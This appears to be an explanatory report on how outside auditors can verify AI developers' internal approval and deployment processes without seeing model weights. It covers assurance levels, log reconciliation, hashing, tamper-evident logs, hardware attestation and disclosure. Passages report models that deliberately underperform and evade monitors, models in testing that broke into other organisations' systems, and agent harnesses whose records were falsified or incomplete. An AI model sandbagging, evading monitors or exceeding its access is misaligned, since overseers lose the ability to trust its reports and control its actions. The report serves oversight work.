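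The reviewer could instead grade the maturity of each process on a five-level scale. If a company has promised to forecast when models will reach dangerous capabilities, level 1 means it makes few forecasts or none. Level 3 means it makes them consistently and managers use them in decisions, and level 5 means its forecasters perform as well as the best anywhere. Companies often aim for level 3. Homewood and colleagues think this method probably goes beyond a compliance review, which needs only one passing level. The method also seems poorly suited to judging an approval rule, because a company with a mature process could still skip the approval that mattered most.

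They combine these choices into three packages. The "Big Four" are the accounting firms Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC.

| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Big Four firm | Big Four firm and an AI evaluation firm | Big Four firm and experts in several fields |
| Information | Structural | Structural and procedural, plus staff interviews | All four kinds |
| Method | Grade the framework as written | Test a short set of controls | Test a detailed set of controls |
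| Disclosure | Announce that a review took place | Publish the overall result and share a summary privately | Publish a summary and share detailed results privately |
| If the company hasn't complied | Delay nothing | Delay certain actions until it complies in a few key areas | Delay certain actions until it complies in key areas |
| Timing | When the company chooses | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

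Companies can mix the packages, but some combinations don't work. For example, a reviewer who sees only structural information usually can't test controls.

The minimalist review would miss the late approval, and the public would learn only that a review took place. A reviewer following the more ambitious package would see the approval email and might hear about the early start from an engineer. Only the comprehensive package gives the reviewer the log. The Illinois audit, with its broad access and published summary, is closest to the comprehensive package. The White House accord, as announced, would apparently let a company choose the minimalist one.

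### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which grade audits by how much confidence they support. The levels differ partly in how much access auditors have to the model. With black-box access, auditors can send prompts to the model and read its answers. Grey-box access gives them a partial view of the model's internals, and white-box access gives them a full view. The costs are the paper's rough estimates, which it describes as very uncertain, and the readiness dates are forecasts from January 2026.

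| Level | Duration | Access | Can detect | Cannot detect | Cost | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions of a model, and a few internal documents | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests reveal, and glaring gaps between policies and documents | Gaps between documents and practice, undisclosed systems, or any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 | Already possible |
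| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access, sample logs, decision records, and interviews across several departments | Negligence, selective reporting of test results, and gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Problems in areas not sampled, hidden training runs, or sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models, and authority to examine any decision | Most concealment, and large undisclosed training runs | Extremely sophisticated deception, or compromised hardware | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
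| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections, and several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

The recommended minimum for frontier AI is AAL-1, and the recommended near-term goal for the most advanced developers is AAL-2. Auditors at these two levels may find mistakes and carelessness, but largely assume the company isn't trying to deceive them. At AAL-3 they no longer assume this, although a very sceptical reader still shouldn't rely on the result when the stakes are very high. AAL-4 is for such cases, for example if the United States and China agreed on safety standards and each wanted proof that the other was complying.

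The forecast for AAL-2 now looks optimistic. It depended on companies and auditors standardising their methods and agreeing on how to protect secrets, but Krywko reported in September that no standard for a rigorous AI audit existed. The dates for AAL-3 and AAL-4 depended on significant investment beginning soon, so they may slip too.

The names of the levels could also mislead accountants, because an AAL specifies what the auditors must look at, while "limited assurance" in accounting does not.

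### Where an audit of records and interviews fits

An outside auditor might spend four months reading approvals, access logs, minutes and incident reports and interviewing staff, but never run a model. This audit is close to AAL-2 in its access to the organisation. One of the paper's sample conclusions at that level is that the auditors "confirmed the release gate was followed for this deployment", which an auditor could largely establish from records. On the technical side, the audit doesn't reach AAL-1, because an auditor at that level has at least tested the model for dangerous capabilities.

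Each level includes the access of the levels below it, so strictly speaking the audit has no level, because nobody tested the model. If the auditor called it AAL-2, readers might think that someone had reproduced some of the company's safety tests. AAL-1 would also be wrong, because it would imply that someone had tested the model and would understate how thoroughly the auditor had compared practice with policy.

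Recent embedded assessments are also hard to assign to a level, because the levels are defined as if duration, depth and breadth increase together, and in practice they haven't. Charnock, Williams and colleagues report that in March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to defeat some of its systems for monitoring internal agents. The employee had much deeper access to internal systems than AAL-1 provides, but only for those three weeks and only to a small part of the company. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days on site at OpenAI investigating the agents involved in the Hugging Face incident, but couldn't query the model involved.

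An auditor could solve this by stating what the audit covered in each of the three areas that Brundage and colleagues want examined: models and systems, computing hardware, and governance. An auditor who relied on records and interviews could report that the evidence on internal approvals was comparable to AAL-2, that nobody had tested the models, and that nobody had checked the company's use of computing power to look for training runs missing from the register.

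Readers could then look elsewhere for the missing evidence, such as an evaluator's tests of the same model. To combine the two reports, they would need each one to identify the exact checkpoint and the dates. Otherwise they might pair a proper approval of one version with reassuring test results from another.

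## What can an auditor certify without inspecting the weights?

Without inspecting the weights, an auditor can certify much about who approved a model, who used it and which version they ran. Claims about what the model might do are harder to certify. Most require someone to run the model, and a few could not be certified even with full access to the weights.

The claim also has to be specific enough to check. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) applies accountants' conditions for accepting an engagement to statements about AI agents. A claim is auditable only if the company has specified four things before anyone looks at the evidence: the policy and its version, the actions and period the claim covers, the records that would settle it (and who writes them), and the rule for reaching a verdict. "Our internal models are under control" specifies none of these. Even for the approval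 rule in the SOC 2 example, the company would need to name the logs that count and who keeps them.

Under Zhao's decision rule, one proven violation contradicts a claim. To support the claim, the auditor needs evidence that the records captured every relevant action and that every such action complied. In all other cases the claim is undecidable, and the auditor should name the missing record. If the company lost a week of access logs in June, for example, the auditor could neither report a violation for that week nor rule one out, though losing the logs is a failing in itself. The rule is stricter than a SOC 2 opinion, in which the auditor can accept a few immaterial exceptions, but it helps auditors work out what evidence each claim needs.

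### Ten claims, sorted by the evidence they need

| Evidence needed | Claim | What would settle it | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records and staff | A safety officer approved every registered model before its recorded launch | Signed approvals and the register | Whether the recorded dates are true |
| Records and staff | Staff ran the tests the policy requires, and the officer saw the results | Test reports, approval memos, interviews | Whether the officer understood them |
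| Surrounding systems | Nobody ran a model before its approval | Usage logs and approvals | Uses that no log recorded |
| Surrounding systems | Only listed people had access to the weights | History of permissions, login records | Who used a shared account |
| Surrounding systems | The version now running is the approved one | Fingerprints of the two files | Changes to the software around the model |
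| Surrounding systems | The register omits no large training run | Records of computing power | Runs on computers outside those records |
| Running the model | The company reported its test results correctly | Repeating a sample of the tests | Tests that nobody repeated |
| Running the model | The tests for dangerous abilities were sound | Skilled attempts to get more out of the model | Abilities that nobody managed to bring out |
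| Unsettled even with the weights | The model is not hiding abilities or aims | No accepted method | Most of the question |
| Unsettled even with the weights | The model is safe to use internally | No accepted method | Most of the question |

The claims about approvals and test reports concern what people did and wrote down. A launch date in the register, for example, is only what somebody typed, so it can't show when staff began using the model. Interviews matter for the test results because a memo can list results the officer never read. Even with interviews, Zhao notes, no record shows what an approver understood.

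To establish that nobody ran a model before it was approved, the auditor needs the usage logs, which exposed the late approval in the earlier example. The current list of permissions doesn't show everyone who has had access to the weights, because an engineer could have gained access in March and lost it in April. If a person and an agent share an account, the auditor may not be able to tell from the logs which of them used it. Checking that the running model is the approved version is easier, because software can compare the two files without anybody reading them. The auditor looks for missing training runs by adding up the computing power that known work used and asking what the company did with the rest.

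An evaluator who can send prompts to the model can repeat some of the company's tests and see whether the scores match. Establishing that the tests were sound is harder. An auditor can sometimes find flaws from documents alone, for instance that staff tested an older version or gave an agent ten minutes for a task that takes hours. But the auditor can't confirm from documents that the tests were good enough, because a low score may mean either that the model lacks a dangerous ability or that the testers failed to bring it out. A skilled evaluator has to try harder to bring out the ability and see whether the score rises.

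Even that may fail if the model underperforms on purpose. Charnock, Williams and colleagues quote OpenAI's finding that its Astra model can deliberately underperform when told to, in ways that evade even monitors built to catch it. Researchers with the weights could study the model's internals for signs of this, but nobody can yet reliably determine a model's aims from its weights. Brundage and colleagues list unknown weaknesses in alignment techniques among the uncertainties that remain even when auditors have full access to every model.

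Whether a model is safe to use internally also depends on its permissions, how well staff monitor it and what they later ask it to do. Someone must then decide how much risk is acceptable, and examining the model can't settle that. So for eight of the ten claims, nobody outside the company needs to see the weights. For the other two, seeing them would help but would not be enough.

### Evidence that the company produces itself

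Almost all the records come from the company under audit. *AS 1105*, the standard on evidence in financial audits from the US audit regulator, the PCAOB, treats evidence as more reliable if it comes from a knowledgeable source outside the company or if the auditor obtains it directly. It treats the company's own information as more reliable if the company has effective controls over it. A usage record that a cloud provider sends straight to the auditor would therefore be better than a spreadsheet that a manager has exported from the developer's logs. Under the standard, more evidence of the same type also can't make up for poor quality, so fifty such spreadsheets would not be much better than one.

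An auditor who relies on the company's own information has to test whether it is accurate and complete, or test the controls meant to keep it that way. For a usage log, this means finding out who can edit it and whether a server can run a model with logging switched off.

Professional auditors often fail to test such data properly. The PCAOB's *Inspection Observations Related to Auditor Use of Data and Reports* (2024) reports that about 17% of the comment forms from its 2021 and 2022 inspections described this failure. Inspectors use these forms to tell audit firms about deficiencies, so the figure is not a share of all audits. Some auditors chose items to test from a company's list without doing enough to check that the list was complete. An auditor of AI governance could easily make the same mistake with a register of models.

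A financial auditor can also ask the client's bank to confirm a balance. Few outsiders know anything about an unreleased model, but a cloud provider may know how much computing power the developer rented, and an outside evaluator may know which version it tested and when. If the developer runs its own data centres and tests its own models, the auditor has neither source and would have to compare records that different teams keep, such as the research team's register and the infrastructure team's logs. This may expose a careless or dishonest team, but it offers little protection against executives who control both teams.

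Zhao's worked example has this weakness. In it, a firm's agent sends emails, and the independent records come from the firm's own mail gateway and the server that grants permissions. Other teams run these systems, so the records are independent of the agent and its team but not of the firm.

### From the register to the systems, and back

An auditor can test whether the deployments in the register happened as described by looking for each model in the serving logs, which record the model version that answered each request. To find unregistered models, the auditor has to start from the logs and look up each version in the register. Accountants make the same distinction in financial audits, where they test separately whether the recorded transactions occurred and whether the company recorded every transaction.

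Suppose a developer's register lists 40 internal deployments in a year, each of a different model version, and the serving logs contain 46 versions. The auditor first looks up each registered version in the logs and finds all 40, each approved before its first use. The auditor then looks up each logged version in the register and finds that six have no entry.

The developer says only its automated tests used four of these six versions, and it produces a written exemption for each. Before accepting this, the auditor should check that someone with authority signed each exemption before the version ran, that the exemption names that version, and that the logs show no other user. Here all four exemptions pass these checks. The other two versions have neither an approval nor an exemption, so they are exceptions.

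| Step | Versions |
|---|---|
| Found in the serving logs | 46 |
| Registered and approved before first use | 40 |
| Not in the register | 6 |
| Covered by a valid written exemption | 4 |
| Exceptions | 2 |

Of the 42 versions that needed approval, two (4.8%) lacked it. An auditor who had started only from the register would have found no exceptions in the other 40, and a larger sample would not have helped, because the register did not list the two unapproved versions.

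The auditor has to match the versions one by one, because the difference between the totals can understate the number of unregistered versions. If only 37 of the 40 registered versions had appeared in the logs, nine of the 46 versions in the logs would have been unregistered, although the totals would still have differed by six. The auditor would also need to find out why three registered versions were missing from the logs. Perhaps nobody used them, or staff ran them on computers whose logs the auditor had not received.

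The auditor should then find out how the two exceptions happened. One might be a retrained copy of an approved model that engineers considered an update. The other might be a version that a team used for nine days because the servers would load any file, registered or not. The second is more serious because other teams could have run unregistered models on machines with poorer logs.

Serving logs can be incomplete too, so the auditor needs to compare them with another source, such as a list of every computer the developer owns or rents. The auditor could also use records of computing power, but these are coarse. A developer with 500,000 chips running all year uses about 4.4 billion chip-hours. If it can account for 97% of that time, and each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the unexplained 3% comes to about 1.9 × 10²⁶ operations. That is almost twice the amount of training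 that brings a model under the Illinois Act, so a discrepancy that an accountant might regard as small could conceal a major training run. Brundage and colleagues describe this kind of accounting as technically challenging, and expect auditors at the lower assurance levels to take claims about computing power on trust. None of these checks would detect a model that appears in no record.

### Fingerprints, tamper-evident logs and hardware attestation

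Three technical aids can make the company's records harder to dispute. The simplest is a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters that a program computes from a file. Changing a single number in the weights changes the hash completely, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. The safety officer's approval could include the hash of the weights, and the server could compute it again whenever it loads a model. If the two hashes match, an auditor knows, without seeing the weights, that staff are running the ones the officer approved.

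A matching fingerprint proves only that two sets of weights are the same, not that the model is safe. Engineers can also give a model new tools, remove a filter or rewrite its standing instructions without changing the weights, so the approval should include fingerprints of those settings too. When engineers compress a model to use less memory, the fingerprint changes even though the model may behave almost as before. Someone then has to establish that the compressed file came from the original.

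A server could also check the approved file and then load a different one. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) proposes to prevent this by computing the fingerprint on the same graphics chips that run the model. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors who can query a model could instead build a statistical signature from its answers and check whether the deployed model answers in the same way.

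In a tamper-evident log, each entry contains the fingerprint of the entry before it, so if someone alters the approval time in entry 500, that entry no longer matches the fingerprint in entry 501. The technique is well established. *Right to History* (2026) describes its use in Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites, and cites work in which a log of 80 million events needed a proof of only three kilobytes. The resources required are therefore unlikely to be the main obstacle.

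A person who controls the whole log can still cheat. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a screening system for AI agents that design genomes, acknowledges this weakness in its own log. An administrator could rewrite the log from some point onwards and recompute all the later fingerprints, or delete the most recent entries, since a shortened chain is still valid. The remedy is to give the latest fingerprint to someone else. If the developer sent its auditor the latest fingerprint every night, it could not later change anything from before that night without the auditor noticing, and the fingerprint would reveal nothing about the log's contents.

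Even then, the log proves only that nobody has altered the records since they were made, not that they were true or complete. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), another tamper-evident system for AI agents, calls completeness "an explicit non-goal" because the system can't guarantee that every event reaches the recorder.

Hardware attestation is evidence of what a computer ran. Some processors have a trusted execution environment, a protected area designed to stop even the computer's operator from reading or altering what happens inside. The processor fingerprints the software it loads there and signs a report containing the fingerprint with a secret key that the operator can't extract. Someone elsewhere can then check the signature and compare the fingerprint with the expected program's. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) explains that a valid signature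 and a matching fingerprint show that the expected program is running, even though the verifier can't inspect the machine.

In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) used this method to test a model without showing it to the auditor. The developer sends its encrypted weights into the protected environment, and the auditor sends the encrypted test questions and code. The environment runs the test and issues a signed statement that ties the result to the fingerprints of the weights, the questions and the code. The developer can't swap in a safer model or see the questions in advance.

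They tried this with a small Llama 3.1 model, which they had to compress to fit, and 500 questions from each of three standard benchmarks. In the protected environment, the compressed model scored 51.4% on a test of general knowledge, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model on an ordinary graphics chip. It produced fewer than two tokens (words or parts of words) a second, compared with 202 on the graphics chip, and 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 instead of $0.12. Much of the difference arose because the protected environment had no graphics chip, and they estimate that a production version with one might cost as little as five times the normal amount. According to Brundage and colleagues, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have also tested mutually protected evaluations on Nvidia's H100 chips, but only with small, non-production systems.

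It isn't clear how soon a developer could do this with its best models. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls scale the main limitation, because the protection did not yet extend across several graphics chips, while the largest training runs use thousands. It relies for this on an earlier source that also reported that Nvidia had suggested adding such support to its next generation of chips, so the limitation may be out of date. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that Google and Amazon offer protected computing in their clouds but not in the services through which customers use AI models.

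Readers of an attestation also have to trust the chip's manufacturer. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) adds that the strength of the evidence depends on how well the manufacturer built the protection and whether the verifier's list of expected programs is up to date. More importantly, attestation covers only the work that runs under it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which is about treaties, treats the search for undeclared work as a separate task because a country could hide or delete some of its certificates. Similarly, a developer could provide perfect attestations for 40 models while running another on different machines. An attested test result also wouldn't show that the test was good.

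### When AI agents write the records

An agent's activity log usually comes from its harness, the software that passes messages between the model and its tools. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang et al., 2026) examined 16 harnesses and found that none kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the harness.

They then made one harness falsify its records. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in 14 others it inserted a sentence the model had never produced. The harness protected its log with a chain of fingerprints, which passed verification all 28 times because the records were already false when the harness wrote them. Records can also be wrong without any intent to deceive. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, rejected some of the model's replies without recording either the reply or the rejection. This or a similar omission affected 19 of 28 runs, and the saved records showed no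 sign of it.

Reading the records more carefully doesn't solve the problem. When Dai and colleagues made one change to each of 115 records, one AI reader identified 49% of the altered copies and wrongly flagged 5% of the originals. A human panel did worse, at 37% and 10%. All the AI readers also overestimated how much of their evidence came from sources other than the agent's own statements. An auditor with millions of entries to read would probably have to delegate much of the work to AI, so these results matter for auditors as well as developers.

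A second, independent record worked much better. Dai and colleagues had separate software log every message between the harness and the model, every program the agent started and every file it changed. They compared this log with the harness's record in both directions, just as the auditor compares the register with the serving logs. In the strictest test, whose rules they had fixed in advance, the comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations. On 84 unaltered records, the check for invented entries raised no false alarms. The check for missing entries flagged 15 of those records, all correctly, because SWE-agent had left something out. The tasks lasted seven minutes at most, so it is uncertain how well this would work for agents that run for days.

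The method also assumes that whoever runs the computers is honest. Dai and colleagues could test this assumption because the company that supplied the model had kept its own copies of all 708 requests in that test. These copies matched the independent log exactly. An AI developer that uses its own unreleased model has no outside supplier. It runs the computers, supplies the model and may have written the harness, so it could in principle change all three records. An auditor would want a separate team to keep the independent log and send the log's fingerprints outside the company every day.

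Approvals need the same care. In Zhao's example, a user confirmed an email in the chat window, according to the agent's log, but the server that issues permissions has no record of granting one, so the confirmation doesn't count as an approval under the firm's policy. Similarly, if an agent at an AI developer asks to start a training run, the approval should be recorded in a system that the agent can't write to, and should specify the run's size and purpose. Otherwise the auditor may have only the agent's word that a person agreed. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that the cybersecurity centre of the US standards institute, NIST, has called for logs that agent systems can't tamper with. Such logs are needed, since METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the transcripts of OpenAI's agents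 in the Hugging Face incident were partly incomplete and unreliable.

### From "the process was followed" to "the risk is acceptable"

Complete, honest records and staff who followed every rule are not enough to show that the risk is acceptable. That conclusion also requires tests good enough to reveal serious dangers, thresholds in the right place, rules that cover the risks that matter, and no important changes since the approval. An auditor of process can check for later changes, but can say much less about the other three. For example, if the policy blocks any model that succeeds at more than half of a set of sabotage tasks, an officer who approves one that succeeds at 45% has complied, whether or not that rate is safe.

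An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on the tests. It assumes that 10 in every 100 models would be dangerous to use internally and that the tests never block a harmless one. The table gives the average number of dangerous models that would go into use.

| | Staff test every model | Staff skip the tests for a random 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Tests catch 60% of dangerous models | 4 | 4.3 |
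| Tests catch 90% of dangerous models | 1 | 1.45 |

With the weaker tests, perfect compliance would prevent only 0.3 of the 4.3 dangerous deployments, and better tests would prevent far more. With the stronger tests, skipped tests account for almost a third of the remaining danger. A compliance audit is therefore more useful at a company whose tests are already good, but an auditor who hasn't examined the tests can't tell readers whether they are good. Skipping would matter more in both cases if staff mainly skipped tests for the most capable models.

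The best reply to this objection is that process failures have themselves caused incidents. Charnock, Williams and colleagues describe several from 2026. At Anthropic, machines for cybersecurity tests were supposed to be isolated but had live internet access, and models got into the systems of three other organisations. One of Meta's models compromised another company's systems after a similar mistake. OpenAI has reported that less than 0.1% of its agent traffic goes unmonitored, but the monitors that read its models' reasoning did not run on the tests that led to the Hugging Face hack. An auditor could have discovered these faults without the weights, by comparing the machines' network settings with the test plan or asking for a list of everything the monitors did not cover.

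But a pure compliance audit might have caught only some of these problems. Anthropic had not intended to allow the internet access, so an auditor who checked the settings should have found it. OpenAI extended its monitoring requirements to tests of this kind only after the incident, which suggests that running them without those monitors may not have broken any rule. The auditor would have had to ask whether the rule was adequate to catch that gap.

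An audit may also improve behaviour before the auditor finds anything. Homewood and colleagues cite research in which employees performed better when they expected an audit. But they warn that an inaccurate review can create a false sense of security. The danger is greatest if a company uses a clean report to justify giving a model more power.

Auditors can learn something about the quality of an approval process from records alone. They could report how many requests the safety officer refused. A year of 42 requests and no refusals might mean that the engineers were careful or that the officer approved requests without scrutiny. Auditors could also compare the predictions in each approval memo with what monitoring later found. If three approved models did things that the officer had considered very unlikely, the tests were probably too weak, even if staff had run them all on time. If monitoring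 found nothing, that would be reassuring only to the extent that the monitors were good at catching such behaviour.

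## How can an auditor see secret records, and what can be published?

Even without access to a developer's model weights, an auditor can learn secrets that would harm the developer if they leaked. These include how many models there are and when staff began using them. Approval memos describe what each model can do and where its safeguards failed in testing. The exemption log lists the places where a safeguard is off, which would help an attacker. Records of computing power show which research the company is prioritizing, and plans for the next approval may reveal a release date.

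Charnock, Williams and colleagues point out that auditors who work on site may also overhear conversations or notice systems outside the scope of the review. Staff may tell them informally about worries they haven't raised with management. That helps the audit, but the same conversation could reveal how engineers solved a training problem, and the developer can't redact that from an auditor's memory.

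Withholding a model's weights only partly reduces the exposure of confidential information. Homewood and colleagues rate organisation charts as low in confidentiality and approval emails as medium, but they rate staff's operational messages as high, the same as a model's architecture.

### How often outsiders cause a breach

There is little evidence on how often auditors leak or misuse what they see. Homewood and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Benaroch that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020, or about 12 a year. A third party can be any outside firm, such as a software supplier, and Homewood and colleagues don't say how many of these incidents involved a reviewer. They also don't say how many outsiders had access to the companies, so the figure can't be turned into a rate.

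Their main example doesn't seem to involve a reviewer. They say an insider at Amazon Web Services noticed a misconfiguration during a security compliance review and later used it to get into the cloud storage of Capital One, an American bank. But the engineer convicted of the theft had left Amazon in 2016, three years before the breach, according to SiliconANGLE's *Former AWS employee convicted in 2019 Capital One hack* (2022). Prosecutors said she built a tool that searched for misconfigured accounts and got into those of more than 30 customers, according to Burnson's *Ex-Amazon cloud worker convicted of massive Capital One hack* (2022). That would mean she found the weakness by scanning from outside.

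Auditors could still leak secrets, but so could the developer's own staff, who see far more and may be able to move straight to a competitor. Charnock, Williams and colleagues argue that an evaluator under strict enough restrictions could in some respects pose a smaller risk than an employee.

### Inside the reading room

Most of the protections that researchers propose are already in use elsewhere. If an auditor came to check a year of approvals, the protections would apply in roughly this order.

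1. Before the visit, the two sides agree on the scope, the records the auditor may read and a way to ask for more. The developer vets each auditor much as it would vet a new employee, and each one signs a confidentiality agreement.
2. On arrival, the auditors hand over their phones and laptops, as visitors to American facilities for highly classified intelligence must. They get company-managed laptops and a lockable room away from the research teams.
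3. Their accounts have *least-privilege* access, meaning only what the task requires. Here that might be read-only access to the model register, the approvals and the usage logs, but not to the training code. The access expires when the visit ends.
4. The developer's systems log every file the auditors open. If someone starts reading about an unrelated project, the security team can ask why or cut off the account.
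5. Before any notes leave the building, someone screens them for secrets. The developer could also put the full notes in escrow, where a neutral party holds them in case of a dispute.
6. Afterwards, the auditors observe a cooling-off period before they may work for a competitor.

Lawyers in patent cases already inspect secret records in a similar way. They read the other side's source code on secured computers at the offices of that side's lawyers. They can't take copies, and each inspection is logged.

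These protections also give the developer some power over the audit. Managers could use the reading log to work out which deployments look suspicious and prepare their explanations. The security team should therefore hide the log from the managers under audit, and the auditor could open every approval so that the log doesn't show which deployments seem suspicious. Escorts are a problem in interviews because an employee is unlikely to criticise the head of research in front of a colleague. Homewood and colleagues suggest interviewing staff privately, surveying them anonymously and explaining clearly what their confidentiality agreements allow them to tell a reviewer. If the company screens the auditor's notes, it should not be able to delete findings.

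Developers and outside researchers disagree about how much access assessors should get by default. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the leading developers, says in its guidance on assessing models that assessors should receive "only the minimum information necessary". Charnock, Williams and colleagues propose that the developer grant relevant requests by default and give the evaluator a specific reason for any refusal. The Forum's rule is sensible for testing a known model, but it works badly for an auditor looking for unregistered models, who can't say in advance which logs will contain evidence of one. A developer could address most of the security concern by letting the auditor search widely on site but take very little away.

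### Bank inspectors and nuclear inspectors

Banks and governments also let inspectors see confidential records. When the European Central Bank inspects a bank on site, the bank must provide secured offices, with workstations in a lockable room and read-only access to the relevant systems. The scope and timetable are set beforehand. In the United States, a federal supervisor keeps staff permanently on site at banks with more than $500 billion in assets. Certain senior examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they examined.

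That last rule is meant to stop examiners from going easy on a future employer, so it is a weaker precedent than it looks. To protect its trade secrets, an AI developer would need a different rule that bars auditors from joining its rivals. Few people have the right expertise, and a long ban would put off good candidates because most of their obvious employers are rivals of one another.

The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, has had to protect industrial secrets since the 1970s. Its inspectors may go only to agreed "strategic points" within declared facilities. The country must consent to each inspector, and its representatives may accompany them. Charnock, Williams and colleagues cite these rules as examples of how to limit what inspectors see, and note that the agency also makes unannounced inspections.

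An AI auditor could adapt the strategic points used in nuclear inspections by agreeing with the developer on a few systems to examine, such as the server that loads the models, that would let it answer the audit's questions. Restricting the auditor to declared facilities would be riskier, because it could miss undeclared ones, just as an audit that only checks the register would miss unlisted models. A developer with a veto over individual auditors could also reject the most persistent ones. Laws or treaties back bank supervisors and nuclear inspectors, whereas a company can end a voluntary review.

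### The Capital One order

Even if an auditor never leaks anything, a court may order the company to hand over the auditor's report. Capital One discovered in July 2019 that someone had stolen data on about 100 million people in the United States and 6 million in Canada. It hired outside lawyers, who hired the security firm Mandiant to investigate and report to them. Customers sued and asked for Mandiant's report.

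American courts generally let a company withhold documents prepared because of a lawsuit, a rule known as work-product protection. Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Court Compels the Production of Cybersecurity Firm's Incident Response Report* (2020) explains the two-part test a court applied to a report Mandiant wrote for Capital One. Litigation had to be a real likelihood when Mandiant wrote the report, and the report had to be one that Mandiant would not have written in essentially the same form otherwise. Capital One met only the first condition. It already had a contract with Mandiant for the same services, and it first paid Mandiant from a budget for "business critical" expenses. The report had also gone to the board, regulators, the bank's external auditor and about 50 employees outside the legal department. In May 2020 a magistrate judge ordered the bank to hand over the report, and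 a district judge upheld the order in June.

The bank and its lawyers appeared to have followed standard practice in hiring the investigators, according to Faegre Drinker's *Disclosure Ordered of Data Breach Incident Response Report Prepared for Outside Counsel* (2020). Later cases have not settled whether such reports are protected from disclosure, and Greenberg Traurig's *Privilege Under Pressure* describes that protection as "by no means assured".

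An annual audit of an AI developer would probably be harder to protect than Mandiant's report, because the company would commission it whether or not anyone sues. The company could hire a law firm to do the audit and claim attorney-client privilege, which covers confidential communications made to get legal advice. But the company can lose that privilege by sharing the advice with certain third parties, and sharing the results is the main point of an outside audit. Privilege also doesn't cover the underlying facts, such as when staff first used a model.

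### What lawyers do to avoid a damaging report

The threat of disclosure changes what people write down. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023) interviewed more than 60 lawyers, investigators, insurers, regulators and others for *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*. They found that lawyers often tell investigators not to recommend improvements and strictly limit who at the client sees the conclusions. Lawyers also prefer investigators who don't know the client's systems well, because an existing relationship had counted against Capital One. Increasingly, they ask for no final report. The security firm CrowdStrike reported that outside lawyers directed 49% of its investigations in 2020.

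Route Fifty's *Lawyers may be limiting threat info sharing* (2022) links the practice directly to the Capital One ruling, after which lawyers "doubled down" on limiting written reports. Interviews are good evidence that this happens but can't show how often, or how much of it the ruling caused. The closest parallel to an audit comes from the same research, as quoted in the FAIR Institute's *Academic Study Uncovers How Legal Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*. Some lawyers said they had tried to keep routine risk assessments from showing glaring weaknesses, for example in red labels.

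If an AI developer's lawyers advise the safety officer to keep objections out of approval memos, the auditor will later find signatures but no sign that anyone disagreed. The company does face a legal risk, however. Homewood and colleagues warn that a review could help establish negligence if it shows that the company knew of a potential harm and did not respond properly. Fixing the problem quickly and recording the fix is a better defence than having no record.

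Contracts can reduce the risk a little. The auditor can promise to tell the developer about any legal demand for its papers, where the law allows, and to ask the court to keep sensitive parts confidential. The developer can promise not to sue the auditor for honest work within the agreed scope, but these promises do not bind a court. Schwarcz and colleagues propose changing the law on breach investigations so that investigators' materials would be confidential whether or not a lawyer was involved, but companies would have to disclose specific evidence and analysis. A similar bargain might suit AI audits. In Illinois, developers already cannot avoid a written report, because the law requires them to publish a summary and a redacted copy, though lawyers could still press for bland wording.

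### What outsiders may receive

In the earlier example, an auditor found 42 model versions that needed approval, two of which did not have it. The table shows what readers would learn about those two versions at each level of disclosure.

| What outsiders receive | What they would learn | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing, not even that an audit took place | No outside pressure to fix anything |
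| Confirmation of a review | The auditor's name, the purpose and the dates | Readers may assume that the result was good |
| Summary | Two of 42 versions lacked approval, and what the company plans to do | Readers can't check the evidence, and a near miss may be left out |
| Redacted report | How the auditor found the two versions and why the controls failed, without sensitive details | The redactions may hide something important |
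| Full report, to the board or a regulator only | Everything the auditor reported, including names and systems | The public depends on the recipients to act |

A company can combine these levels, for instance by giving its board the full report and the public a summary. Confirmation alone has a precedent in nuclear power, where operators review each other's plants through the World Association of Nuclear Operators. The results are confidential, but a plant may announce that a review took place. Companies treat SOC 2 reports similarly.

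Charnock, Williams and colleagues want evaluators to publish detailed reports at least quarterly. For a process audit, much of the useful detail isn't very secret. If the number of models is sensitive, the auditor could instead publish the failure rate of about 5% and say whether either model was among the company's most capable. The name of the server that loaded an unregistered file can stay private, at least until engineers have fixed the problem.

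Some agreements may also include an exit clause, which lets the developer block publication of the findings as long as the public learns the purpose and dates of the review. This could persuade a nervous company to take part, but it makes the worst findings the least likely to appear, so a review that ends without published findings is a warning sign.

### Who holds the black pen

The developer knows best which details are dangerous, but it also has the strongest motive to hide failures. One compromise is to let the auditor control the text and the developer remove only certain kinds of information. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed limiting removals to information that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party. The developer could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable.

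Two of these grounds are broad. Almost any bad finding about a company's best model is commercially sensitive in some sense, and legal privilege would give companies a reason to route awkward matters through their lawyers, as they already do after security breaches. A narrower rule might let the developer remove a trade secret from a finding but require it to leave the finding in, reworded if necessary.

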